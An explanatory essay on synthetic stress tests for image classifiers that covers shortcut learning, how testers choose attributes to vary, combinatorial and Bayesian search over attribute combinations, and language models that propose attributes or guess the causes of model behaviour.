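# What Synthetic Stress Tests Miss: Attribute Lists, Generator Bias and Unforeseen Shortcuts

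## What a synthetic stress test is and what it needs to find a shortcut

A synthetic stress test checks a trained machine-learning model on inputs that a generative model has made or altered. The tester picks a property that should not matter, such as the background behind a dog, varies it while keeping the correct answer the same, and checks whether the model's output changes. Most of these tests are run on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Testers hope to find shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on even though it predicts the label reliably only in the training data, not in use.

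*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital, using little information about the lungs.

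Ordinary testing does not catch this, because developers usually score the finished model on a random part of their data that they set aside, and those scans carry the same tokens as the training scans. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape or position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures drawn the same way. The experimenters found that the network had learned position only when they moved the shapes and accuracy fell to chance.

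Real photographs that break the usual pairing are often scarce. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) point out that classifiers are most likely to fail on kinds of image that are rare in the training data, and a test collection may contain none of these. A generative model can produce them on request.

### The steps of the test

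Suppose a tester worries that a model that recognises cows relies partly on the grass around them. The tester first picks an attribute, which is a property of the input that the test can vary. Here the attribute is the background, with the values grass, beach and street. All the attributes and values available to a test make up its attribute vocabulary.

The tester can then generate pictures from scratch, such as a batch of cows on a beach and another of cows on grass, or take an existing photograph of a cow on grass and replace the grass. The edited photograph is a counterfactual image, one altered in a single respect and otherwise as close as possible to the original. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, explain why edited pairs are stronger evidence. Freshly generated faces with light and dark skin may also differ in other ways,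 and any of those differences could cause a gap in the classifier's output. Deciding what counts as a single change still takes some judgement. If a test makes a face older, the hair should probably go grey as well, and their method needs a causal graph of the attributes to settle such cases.

Generating images from scratch needs no starting photograph, so it can produce combinations of attributes that nobody has photographed. Metzen and colleagues fill a prompt template with values for several attributes at once and generate a batch of images for each combination. The images in a batch vary in everything the prompt leaves open, so the tester has to judge the batch as a whole.

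The next step is to filter out the generator's mistakes. Some pictures show a cow but no beach, others show a beach but no cow, and a few look like nothing in the real world. A missing beach makes the tested model look more reliable than it is, while a missing cow produces a false alarm, since the model is right not to answer "cow". A validator, either a person or another model, rejects such images before the test.

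What remains is to run the tested model and compare its answers. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, write the standard as an equation:

P(t̂ | I(s = s₁)) = P(t̂ | I(s = s₂))

Here I is the image, s the attribute that varies between the values s₁ and s₂, and t̂ the classifier's prediction. The prediction should be the same for both versions of the image. In practice it never is exactly, so the tester must decide what counts as a difference. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to rewrite image captions, records changes in confidence as well as in accuracy, because an edit can lower the classifier's confidence without changing its final answer. Dash and colleagues compare each edited face with a copy that has passed through the generator without an edit, so that traces of the generator appear in both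 images. Using this comparison, they found that a classifier for "attractive" faces responded to pale skin but not to a necklace.

### How a generator turns words into pictures

Many current generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in small steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, published in 2021, describes the method behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. To save computation, the method works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, instead of on the pixels. During training, the program adds random noise to latents of real images and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to remove a little at each step, and decodes the final latent into an image.

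The prompt enters at every step. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) sets out, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and layers known as cross-attention connect these to the picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, give the formula for the connection:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the features of the half-finished picture, K from the words of the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors. Each entry of M is a weight for how strongly one word affects one pixel. Pixels that are becoming part of a bear have high weights for the word "bear".

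This mechanism matters to a stress test because naive editing does not work. Hertz and colleagues show that changing one word often yields a completely different picture, even from the same starting noise; adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape. A tester who compared those two dogs would not know what the classifier had responded to. Their remedy is to run both prompts from the same noise and copy the weights M from the original run into the edited one, which keeps the layout in place. The number of steps for which to copy them is a setting, and both extremes are bad. Without copying, nothing guarantees that any of the original survives. With copying at every step, a prompt changed from "bicycle" to "car" can still produce a bicycle. So an editor that preserves the original very faithfully may also fail to make the change. (Real photographs need an extra operation, inversion,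 which works back to a noise pattern from which the generator can reproduce the photograph.)

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion typically comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, and another turns each text into a vector of the same length. In a batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched combinations. CLIP can also classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes and choosing the best match.

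CLIP may therefore encode the prompt inside the generator, score the finished pictures as a validator, or be the tested model itself. If the generator and the validator use the same text encoder, the validator could easily fail to catch a phrase that the generator misrepresents.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

The procedure works best when someone already suspects a particular feature. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues erased the pacemaker from a chest X-ray, and the disease classifier's output fell from 0.80 to 0.19. To check that such shifts reflect how much a classifier relies on the pacemaker, they trained enlarged-heart classifiers on three sets of X-rays, in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the diseased cases had a pacemaker. Adding or removing the pacemaker changed the output by an average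 of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively.

The order is right, but the output still moved by 0.12 with the 50 per cent set, which was balanced, so pacemakers carried no information about the disease. Part of the reason may be that the edits sometimes change more than the target, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment with chest drains and collapsed lungs, the output of the most biased classifier moved by only 0.13. Comparison with a balanced model is useful because a shift of about this size is background in one dataset and evidence of a strong shortcut in the other. The direction of the edit also matters. For the same biased classifier, adding a drain raised the output by 0.22 but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so a tester who had only removed drains might well have passed the model.

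Weng and colleagues could do all this because they knew which shortcut they were looking for. They had X-rays with annotations for pacemakers and drains, trained a separate classifier on those annotations to steer the edits, and built comparison models around the same feature. None of this is available for a shortcut that nobody has named. The test follows the same steps, but its vocabulary may not include the shortcut, and nobody has prepared the generator to edit it.

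People do leave attributes off their lists. Li and Xu observe that experts who audit face classifiers think of age and gender but may overlook hair length or the presence of children, both of which can correlate with gender. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint. The experimenters had assumed that the rats must be using colour because the task was designed around it. The story is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

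*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct measurement, using related methods that explain a model's output by highlighting image regions, scoring concepts or ranking training examples. In a study of 200 people, participants received these explanations and judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. None of the methods helped the uninformed group detect the problem. Only concept scoring helped the informed group, and only when the signals were visible. The study did not use generated test images, so it applies to stress tests by analogy, but I see no obvious reason why a tester without a hypothesis would do better with a generator than with a heat map.

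Synthetic stress tests can discover new shortcuts. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose attributes, generate and edit images, and revise its proposals based on the scores. This revealed that CLIP's image encoder associates teachers with classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, associates pedestrians with crosswalks. Li and colleagues describe these dependencies as previously unreported. A person might also guess both if asked, so they are weaker evidence that the method can find oddities like the metal token.

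### Three conditions for a discovery

A synthetic stress test can find a shortcut only if someone or something proposes the attribute, the generator renders it, and the measurement registers the tested model's response. The test could miss the metal token at any of these steps. A tester might list age, sex and scanner type and never think of tokens. The generator might draw X-rays with no recognisable token. Or the token might move the model's output from 0.95 to 0.70 while the tester counts only changed diagnoses.

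Take a shortcut at random from all those the tested model has. The chance that the test discovers it is

P(discovery) = P(proposed) × P(rendered | proposed) × P(registered | rendered)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the last factor applies to attributes that have met both earlier conditions. The formula does not assume the conditions are independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three factors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, which gives a product of 0.144. Out of 100 shortcuts, the vocabulary contains 60, the generator renders 18 of those, and the measurement registers about 14. The table shows the effect of improving one part or another.

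| Change to the test (invented figures) | Calculation | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Generator renders every proposed attribute | 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The same, and the measurement registers every response | 0.6 × 1 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary contains every shortcut, generator as before | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |

With these figures, the generator is clearly the first thing to improve, since perfecting it more than triples the chance of discovery, to 0.48. Perfecting the measurement as well raises the chance only to 0.60, because the other 40 shortcuts are not in the vocabulary and no image tests them on purpose. In general, neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed P(proposed). The chance in the bottom row is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the newly listed attributes are as easy to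 draw as the old ones.

The images themselves can also prompt new proposals. In one run by Li and colleagues, the agent first concluded that a model favoured teddy bears in educational settings, then looked at the highest-scoring images and revised this to teddy bears that a child was interacting with. In such a loop, a better generator could also raise P(proposed), though P(proposed) would still limit the chance of finding a shortcut.

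P(rendered | proposed) also differs from the render rate, which is the share of images generated for a condition that show it. P(rendered | proposed) is the chance that enough images show the attribute for the chosen measurement to work, and "enough" depends on the measurement. Metzen and colleagues score a batch by its median, which keeps a few faulty images from deciding the result. But if a watermark sharply lowers the tested model's score and only 30 per cent of the images in the batch contain one, the median lies among the other 70 per cent and the batch looks normal.

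A tester can catch that failure by looking through the pictures and counting watermarks. They can also check for a weak measurement by running the test on a model with a deliberately planted shortcut. But if nobody proposed an attribute, the tester has no pictures or scores for it to check.

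## Writing the list of attributes by hand

A tester who writes an attribute vocabulary by hand can start from the operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which the developers intend a system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the document might cover road types, weather and times of day. Because a generator cannot use such a document directly, the tester has to break it down into attributes, list a few values for each, and write a prompt with a gap for each attribute.

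Metzen and colleagues call their version of this procedure PromptAttack. In their main experiment, they looked for conditions in which five image classifiers mistake a minivan for some other vehicle. All five had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The vocabulary had five attributes:

| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 4 | front, side, rear |
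| Size | 4 | small, large, huge |
| Colour | 13 | black, orange, purple |
| Weather | 6 | rainy, snowy, foggy |
| Background | 15 | forest, beach, street, people |

The template is "[viewpoint] view of [size] [colour] minivan in front of [weather] [background]", so one prompt might describe the front view of a huge blue minivan in front of a rainy garden. The lists for size, colour and weather each include a blank, which leaves that attribute out of the prompt. Metzen and colleagues found that a blank can work better when an attribute is irrelevant, because a simpler prompt is easier for the generator to follow. A template also produces some strange phrases, such as "sunny people" and "lightning house".

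To keep the correct label fixed, Metzen and colleagues chose only conditions in which a minivan is still unmistakably a minivan. They also ignored confusions with the most closely related ImageNet classes, since those vehicles can look much like minivans.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

The five lists give 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups. Testing all of them with 16 images each would require almost 300,000 images. Metzen and colleagues tested 1,230 subgroups, or 6.6 per cent, and chose them by combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering.

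The method relies on the observation that few ordinary software failures need many more than two conditions at once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. In one NASA application, 67 per cent of the failures depended on just one value, 93 per cent on at most two, and 98 per cent on at most three. None of the failures in the systems they studied needed more than six. If this pattern holds, a tester can skip most of the complete combinations, as long as every small combination appears in at least one test.

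A small example shows how this works. Suppose a test of a cow classifier has three attributes with two values each, which makes eight combinations. These four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Background | Time | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grass | day | brown |
| 2 | grass | night | white |
| 3 | beach | day | white |
| 4 | beach | night | brown |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. If the classifier fails on every beach at night, test 4 will expose it. But no row has a white cow on a beach at night, so the tests will miss a failure that needs all three of those values.

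Three-way coverage means that for any three attributes, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Each test can contain only one combination of background, colour and weather, the three attributes with the longest lists, so the minivans need at least 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 tests. A set of 1,230 is therefore close to the minimum. Four-way coverage would need at least 4,680 tests.

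There is no such guarantee for a failure that depends on four attributes. Viewpoint, colour, weather and background have 4,680 possible combinations, and 1,230 tests can cover at most 26 per cent of them. The tests will include some of these combinations by chance. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, describe a test set built for five-way coverage that caught every fault seeded in a program, including some that needed as many as nine conditions. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), which recommends combinatorial testing for neural networks that detect objects, notes that testers typically combine it with random sampling for this reason.

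The reassuring figures from NASA also describe programs that people wrote, in which a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions. A neural network adds up many weak cues, and it isn't obvious that its failures should depend on so few conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that if no failure depends on more than t values, testing all combinations of t values is equivalent to testing everything.

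### The small orange minivan

In the best-known result of the minivan experiment, ViT-B/16, one of the five classifiers, labelled 300 of 1,000 images of a small orange minivan as snowplows. The images showed the minivan from behind, in front of a snowy forest. Metzen and colleagues compared these with rear views of a plain minivan, changing the size, colour, weather or background one at a time. The classifier consistently recognised the minivan after each change. This is the experiment's strongest case for testing combinations, because a tester who varied one attribute at a time would have missed the error.

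They suggest a plausible explanation. Snowplows appear in front of snowy forests more often than minivans do, and more of them are orange. A rear view also hides the plough, so the classifier cannot use its absence to rule out a snowplow. Each cue is harmless alone. The images themselves do not seem to be at fault, because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, labelled only 1 per cent of its sample as snowplows, against 25 per cent for an older one, VGG16. (A small check on real photographs also produced snowplow labels.)

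It is less clear how many of the changes are necessary, because the comparison goes straight from one change to all four and every picture in it is a rear view. A separate analysis, which divided the variation in the classifiers' scores among the attributes, suggests that at least three attributes matter for snowplows. Three-way coverage was certain to include a failing case if orange, snow and forest are enough to cause the failure. It was not certain to if the rear view is also necessary, because the test with an orange minivan in a snowy forest could have shown a huge minivan from the front. Nobody knows how many similar failures exist among the 17,490 subgroups that the experiment left out.

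A more recent experiment with a different kind of model, one that answers questions about photographs, gives some idea of how much a reduced set can miss. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) degraded the image in five ways, such as blur, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations for each question, so they could check what any smaller test would have found. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that had survived each change on its own. In one example, slight blur and a few misread characters each left the answer "Black" intact, but together they changed it to "Brown".

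Wan and Wang also tried sets of 25 tests with pairwise coverage, which found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Running 25 tests in an order based on where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. These percentages don't carry over to generated scenes of minivans, because blur and typing errors are much simpler and a question counts as vulnerable if any of its 400 combinations fails. But they suggest that using earlier failures to choose tests can work better than spreading the tests evenly.

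### Searching the same list faster

Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, apply that idea to a test that uses generated images. The model they test decides whether a picture contains a dog, and it is more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The vocabulary covers four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints, which makes 1,344 combinations. Removing the impossible ones, such as sunshine at night or snow inside a house, leaves 1,032.

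They first evaluated all 1,032 combinations so that they could compare search methods against the results. For each combination, they generated images until 50 had passed an automatic filter, which sometimes took hundreds of attempts. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination.

Their preferred method is Bayesian optimization, a standard way to search when each measurement takes a lot of time or computation. It starts by testing ten random combinations of attributes and fitting a simple model that predicts the classifier's accuracy from the attribute values. It then tests the combination that the model predicts is most likely to score lower than any so far, refits the model with the result, and repeats. If dogs at night and blue dogs have both scored badly, it will test a blue dog at night early.

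The search found all 103 combinations in the worst tenth after about 300 evaluations, according to the graph's caption, or about 40 per cent of the total (some 410), according to the text. At 12 minutes each, that is 60 or 82 hours, instead of 200 for evaluating every combination. Le Coz and colleagues report that combinatorial testing did little better than picking at random.

That comparison is a bit unfair to combinatorial testing. The set that Le Coz and colleagues label three-way contains 61 combinations, which is roughly what pairwise coverage needs, while three-way coverage of their lists would need about 200. They also scored each method by how quickly it reached low-accuracy conditions. A covering set spreads its tests evenly by design, so it should score about the same as a random sample. It does guarantee that every small combination of attribute values is tested, whereas Bayesian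 optimization can guarantee this only after trying everything. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a combination that is hard for different reasons from the rest. The orange minivan may be such a case, because their predictor is linear and adds up a separate contribution for each attribute value, and none of the minivan's values caused trouble alone.

The search never adds to the list of five attributes, so making it faster doesn't change P(proposed). In the dog pictures, the generator tended to add sunglasses at the beach and umbrellas in the rain, and neither was on the list. If accuracy falls in the rain, the search will correctly identify rain as a bad condition, but the cause may be the umbrella, and the results can't separate the two.

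The same holds for other efficient designs. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) borrows fractional factorial designs from statistics, which estimate the separate effect of each attribute from a small, balanced selection of combinations. Five yes/no attributes would need eight images instead of 32, though the experiments used sets of 400 or more, so they don't show how well eight would work. In one trial, Sarkar planted a shortcut by making the horizontal position of a simple shape predict its class. The analysis flagged position, which it could do because position was one of the five properties that the image generator exposed as settings. Sarkar says that anything the generator does not expose is out of scope, and that failures caused by interactions between attributes may need larger designs.

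### Typing in an attribute

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes it much easier to add an attribute. Users of its system, ZOOM, type a list of words, such as "beard", "lipstick" and "pale skin" for a face classifier. ZOOM needs no labelled test images and no retraining when the list changes.

For each attribute, ZOOM uses CLIP to encode two phrases, such as "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", and subtracts one vector from the other. It then translates the difference into a direction in the internal settings of an image generator called StyleGAN. Moving along that direction should add or remove eyeglasses and leave the rest of the face alone. With several attributes, the edited image is

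x̂ = G(s + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Here G is the generator, s holds the settings for the original face, each d is the direction for one attribute, and each w is how far to move along it. ZOOM adjusts the weights step by step to push the tested model towards the opposite answer. Penalties keep the overall image similar and discourage changes to the feature the model is supposed to detect. ZOOM ranks the attributes by editing them one at a time and recording the average change in the model's output.

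Luo and colleagues tested ZOOM's ranking of attributes by planting shortcuts in the training data. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 young faces with bangs and 10,000 older faces without them, but only 100 young faces without bangs and 100 older faces with them. "Bangs" was already on the attribute list, and ZOOM ranked it first. This shows that ZOOM can pick out a listed shortcut, but not that a user would have thought to list it.

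Luo and colleagues also found that ZOOM's results depend heavily on the list. With five attributes, it flipped an age classifier's answer for 62 per cent of faces. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91 per cent, while running the search for longer after that added only 2 points. More attributes give the editor more ways to change a face, so the increase doesn't measure how many new shortcuts were exposed. The researchers name the need for domain knowledge as a limitation, since the user has to supply relevant attributes.

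### What one more attribute costs

In a test that covers every combination of attributes, adding one yes/no attribute doubles the work. If Le Coz and colleagues had wanted to know whether a watermark affects the dog classifier, they would have needed versions of all 1,032 combinations with and without one, or 2,064 combinations in total, which would take about 400 hours. In general, k extra yes/no attributes multiply the number of combinations by 2ᵏ, so ten would turn 200 hours into roughly 205,000, or 23 years on the same processor.

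Combinatorial testing avoids most of this increase. If the minivan test gained a yes/no attribute, the minimum number of tests for three-way coverage would still be 1,170, because the three longest lists would be the same. But the number of subgroups would double to 37,440, so 1,230 tests would reach 3.3 per cent of them instead of 6.6. The tests would also cover a smaller share of the larger combinations, where the orange minivan may belong. ZOOM also avoids the doubling, because a new attribute adds only one more weight to adjust.

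A tester with a fixed budget sensibly chooses the attributes most likely to matter. Background goes on the list because it has caused problems before, while a metal token in the corner of an X-ray is left off because it probably does nothing. But there are so many unlikely attributes that together they can include most of the shortcuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester can think of 10 suspects, each with a 20 per cent chance of being a shortcut, and that 2,000 other attributes each have a 0.5 per cent chance. On average, 2 of the suspects and 10 of the other attributes will be shortcuts, so the list misses most of the shortcuts even though each suspect was a better choice than any attribute left off.

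The tester could cover more attributes by testing them one at a time instead of in combination. At 12 minutes each, all 2,000 would take 400 hours, the same as adding a single watermark to the full dog test. This would be a sensible first pass for simple shortcuts such as the token, but it would miss combinations such as the orange minivan. A person working from a design document is also unlikely to come up with 2,000 attributes.

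### Why testers still write lists

Still, a handwritten list ties the test to the intended use. If a vehicle must work in fog, the tester can add fog to the list so that the prompts include it. Metzen and colleagues found that naming conditions in the prompt covers a domain far more evenly than a general request for pictures of cars.

A list is also the right way to test for a known harm. After reports that a Google photo service had labelled two Black people as gorillas, Metzen and colleagues checked whether other classifiers make similar errors. They varied age, gender, region, hair and background, and compared only the scores for "human" and "ape". For some subgroups, including old African men with long hair, one classifier gave "ape" the higher score in up to 25 per cent of the images. The generated men looked rather alike, so the result probably applies to a narrower group than the prompt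 describes. Even so, testers should check for an error this serious deliberately rather than rely on a search that might miss it.

The test is also easy to repeat. A tester can save the prompts and images and use them to test every new version of a model, so a change in the results reflects a change in the model. Metzen and colleagues compared five classifiers on the same conditions this way. Results on images from a new version of the generator aren't comparable with earlier results, so the tester has to keep using the old images or run the old models on the new ones too.

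Finally, other people can check a written list. The one that Le Coz and colleagues printed omits fog, although fog appears in several of their sample prompts, and a reader can quickly spot the mismatch. The reader might also notice that the list omits collars, leads and people.

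## Letting language models propose the attributes

A language model can suggest collars, leads and people as quickly as any reader of that list, and then hundreds more attributes, so several research groups have used language models to write the attribute vocabulary. In LANCE, the caption-rewriting test from 2023, a language model uses a description of each photograph to select something to change, without anyone entering attributes by hand.

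### How LANCE edits a photograph

LANCE starts with a labelled photograph. A captioning model called BLIP-2 writes a description of at least 20 words, and a second model rewrites that caption with one element changed. Prabhu and colleagues made this second model by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a small language model, on about 600 sample edits that they had collected from GPT-3.5. The edits come in five types, illustrated here with a caption about a man walking a brown dog:

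| Edit type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | who or what performs the action | a woman walking a brown dog |
| Object | what the action is done to | a man walking a horse |
| Background | the place or the weather | a man walking a brown dog in the snow |
| Adjective | a descriptive word | a man walking a black dog |
| Domain | the kind of image | a painting of a man walking a brown dog |

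A filter discards edits that seem to change the correct label, since an image of a dog edited into a horse is no longer a fair test of dog recognition. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edits by hand and found that the filter rarely made a mistake.

Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, using inversion and copied attention weights to preserve the rest of the scene. A new background needs less copying than a new hair colour, so the program tries several settings and uses CLIP to check the results. The check measures

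cos(I′ − I, T′ − T)

where I and I′ are CLIP's vectors for the original and edited images, and T and T′ are its vectors for the two captions. A high value means that the picture has changed in the same direction as the words. The tested model then classifies the original and the edited photograph.

### What drops out along the way

Prabhu and colleagues say their test covers an "unconstrained, automatically discovered set of attributes". The set is less constrained than a manually written list, but every step of the method narrows it.

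The language model works only from the caption, not the photograph. It can add a background or an adjective that the caption lacks, but if the caption leaves out a small watermark, no edit can remove or replace it. The metal token on the X-ray would first have to appear in a short caption, and captions usually describe the main things in a picture.

The researchers also chose the five edit types themselves. They call the list "by no means exhaustive" and say that camera angle or lighting would be easy to add, but someone has to think of them first. Because each edit changes a single element, LANCE would probably not have found the small orange minivan in the snowy forest.

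The image check can also remove edited pictures that the generator has drawn correctly, because a picture is likely to fail if CLIP's vectors barely reflect the change. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are also hard to put into words.

The language model wrote about 35,000 edited captions for ImageNet photographs, but the finished test set has 781 edited images for 750 originals. That is roughly ten edited images for each edit type in each class, so a particular value, such as one breed of dog, may appear only once or twice.

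Something similar happened in *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o suggested 12,848 attributes that might bias a model, based on the captions of a general photo collection. A filter for social relevance left 3,857, from which the author defined five broad categories. The filter makes sense for a study of social bias, but it would probably have removed a watermark.

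A proposer can also work directly from the training data. In *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It suggests surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. Each suggestion comes with a short program that returns true or false for any text, which makes it easy to check where the pattern occurs. This check is harder for images, because finding a metal token in a million scans usually takes another trained model.

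### What the edits did to accuracy

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes with 50 photographs each. They picked classes for which classifiers were already known to rely heavily on context, so there were probably shortcuts to find. For comparison, they ran the photographs through the generator without an edit, and they also made a set of edits by replacing a random word in each caption. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly:

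| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word changes | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

The second row shows that passing images through the generator barely lowers accuracy by itself. For ResNet-50, random word changes lowered accuracy by about 1 point and LANCE's edits lowered it by almost 6, so choosing edits by type does find harder images. The advantage is less clear when an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the classifier's top five. By that measure, random changes lowered accuracy slightly more than LANCE's edits did for both ResNet-50 and CLIP.

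Part of the drop may also come from pictures that no longer show the right object. In one failure, the program turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". When 15 people looked at a sample of 50 edited images, they judged the original label still plausible in 95 per cent of cases. If the other 5 per cent are typical, and ResNet-50 had classified all of those photographs correctly before the edit, they could account for up to 5 of its 5.8 lost points. That is the worst case and the sample is small, but regenerating the photographs without an edit can't rule it out. (The generator sometimes changes a person's apparent gender or race as well, which makes it harder to say what the classifier responded to.)

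A drop in average accuracy doesn't identify a shortcut either. To find shortcuts, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits within each class and looked for the groups that changed the classifier's confidence most. They found that ResNet-50 was sensitive to the background colour behind howler monkeys and to the type of vehicle around a seat belt.

### The huskies and the schnauzers

A finding about dog sleds best supports the claim to discover unknown biases. When an edit turned the huskies in one photograph into schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. Prabhu and colleagues suggest this is because few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling sleds. That may not be the whole explanation, because the classifier's confidence also fell sharply when edits replaced the huskies with other popular sledding breeds.

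They illustrate the finding with example photographs but don't give an accuracy for each breed. Changing the breed also changes the dog's coat, ears and often its size, so the classifier may be responding to some of these features rather than to breed itself. Still, the suspicion is specific enough for a tester to follow up with more images.

The vocabulary that Le Coz and colleagues wrote for their dog classifier doesn't include breed, so a tester could have run all 1,032 combinations without learning anything about huskies. This counts in favour of machine proposals, which supplied a detail that a careful handwritten list had left out.

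But "subject" was one of the five edit types from the start, and the dogs were in the caption. The program found an unforeseen value for a type of attribute the researchers had foreseen. If they had left out subject edits, it would have had little reason to change the dogs. The metal token is a harder case, because a tester would have to foresee that marks left by the imaging process matter. The dog-sled result shows that a language model can fill in a category well, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can supply a missing one.

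### Guessing the cause of a known behaviour

Language models have improved a great deal since LLaMA-7B, so LANCE is weak evidence of how well current ones guess. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this more recently in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of the behaviour of language models themselves. They took four odd behaviours from a published paper that had traced each one to a cause, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The reported cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

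Karvonen and colleagues wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times per model and behaviour, for 80 attempts in total. A third model judged whether any hypothesis matched the reported cause. The first guess was right in 57 attempts, and one of the first three was right in 74, or 92.5 per cent. The worst result was for the Russian answers, where Opus 4.5 identified the cause within three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts.

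These numbers are impressive, but the experiment was small. The 80 attempts cover only four behaviours, all of which somebody had already explained. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so their wording may have contained hints. Karvonen and colleagues chose the two models because their training had ended before the four cases became public. The models were fairly old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

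They also expect that a frontier model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to explain an unexpected behaviour approximately, but they did not measure this. If it were true of image classifiers, it would help stress testing considerably, because testing 100 attributes one at a time would take 20 hours at the 12 minutes per condition that Le Coz and colleagues needed.

In all four cases, the language model was given a symptom to explain. Someone who sees English prompts producing Russian answers can work backwards to the training data. But a shortcut often produces no symptom until the model is in use. Before anyone tried the pneumonia classifier on scans from new hospitals, a tester could only have asked what might go wrong with a model that seemed to work. That question has far more plausible answers, and the four cases don't show how often a language model would include the right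 one in its list.

A language model can help rank an existing list of guesses. Karvonen and colleagues had an automated investigator edit prompts and measure how the answers of Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, changed. Gemma misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other models then predicted which edits would change the behaviour. Given one edit that did and one that did not, Opus 4.8 rated the effective edit as more likely to work about 81 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro did about as well.

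This comparison is fairly demanding, because the investigator had considered all the ineffective edits worth trying. But the researchers had filtered out behaviours without a concrete cause, which are presumably the hardest to predict. A tester can use a ranking of this quality to decide which attributes to try first, but it isn't good enough to justify discarding the bottom half of the list.

### Searching without a symptom

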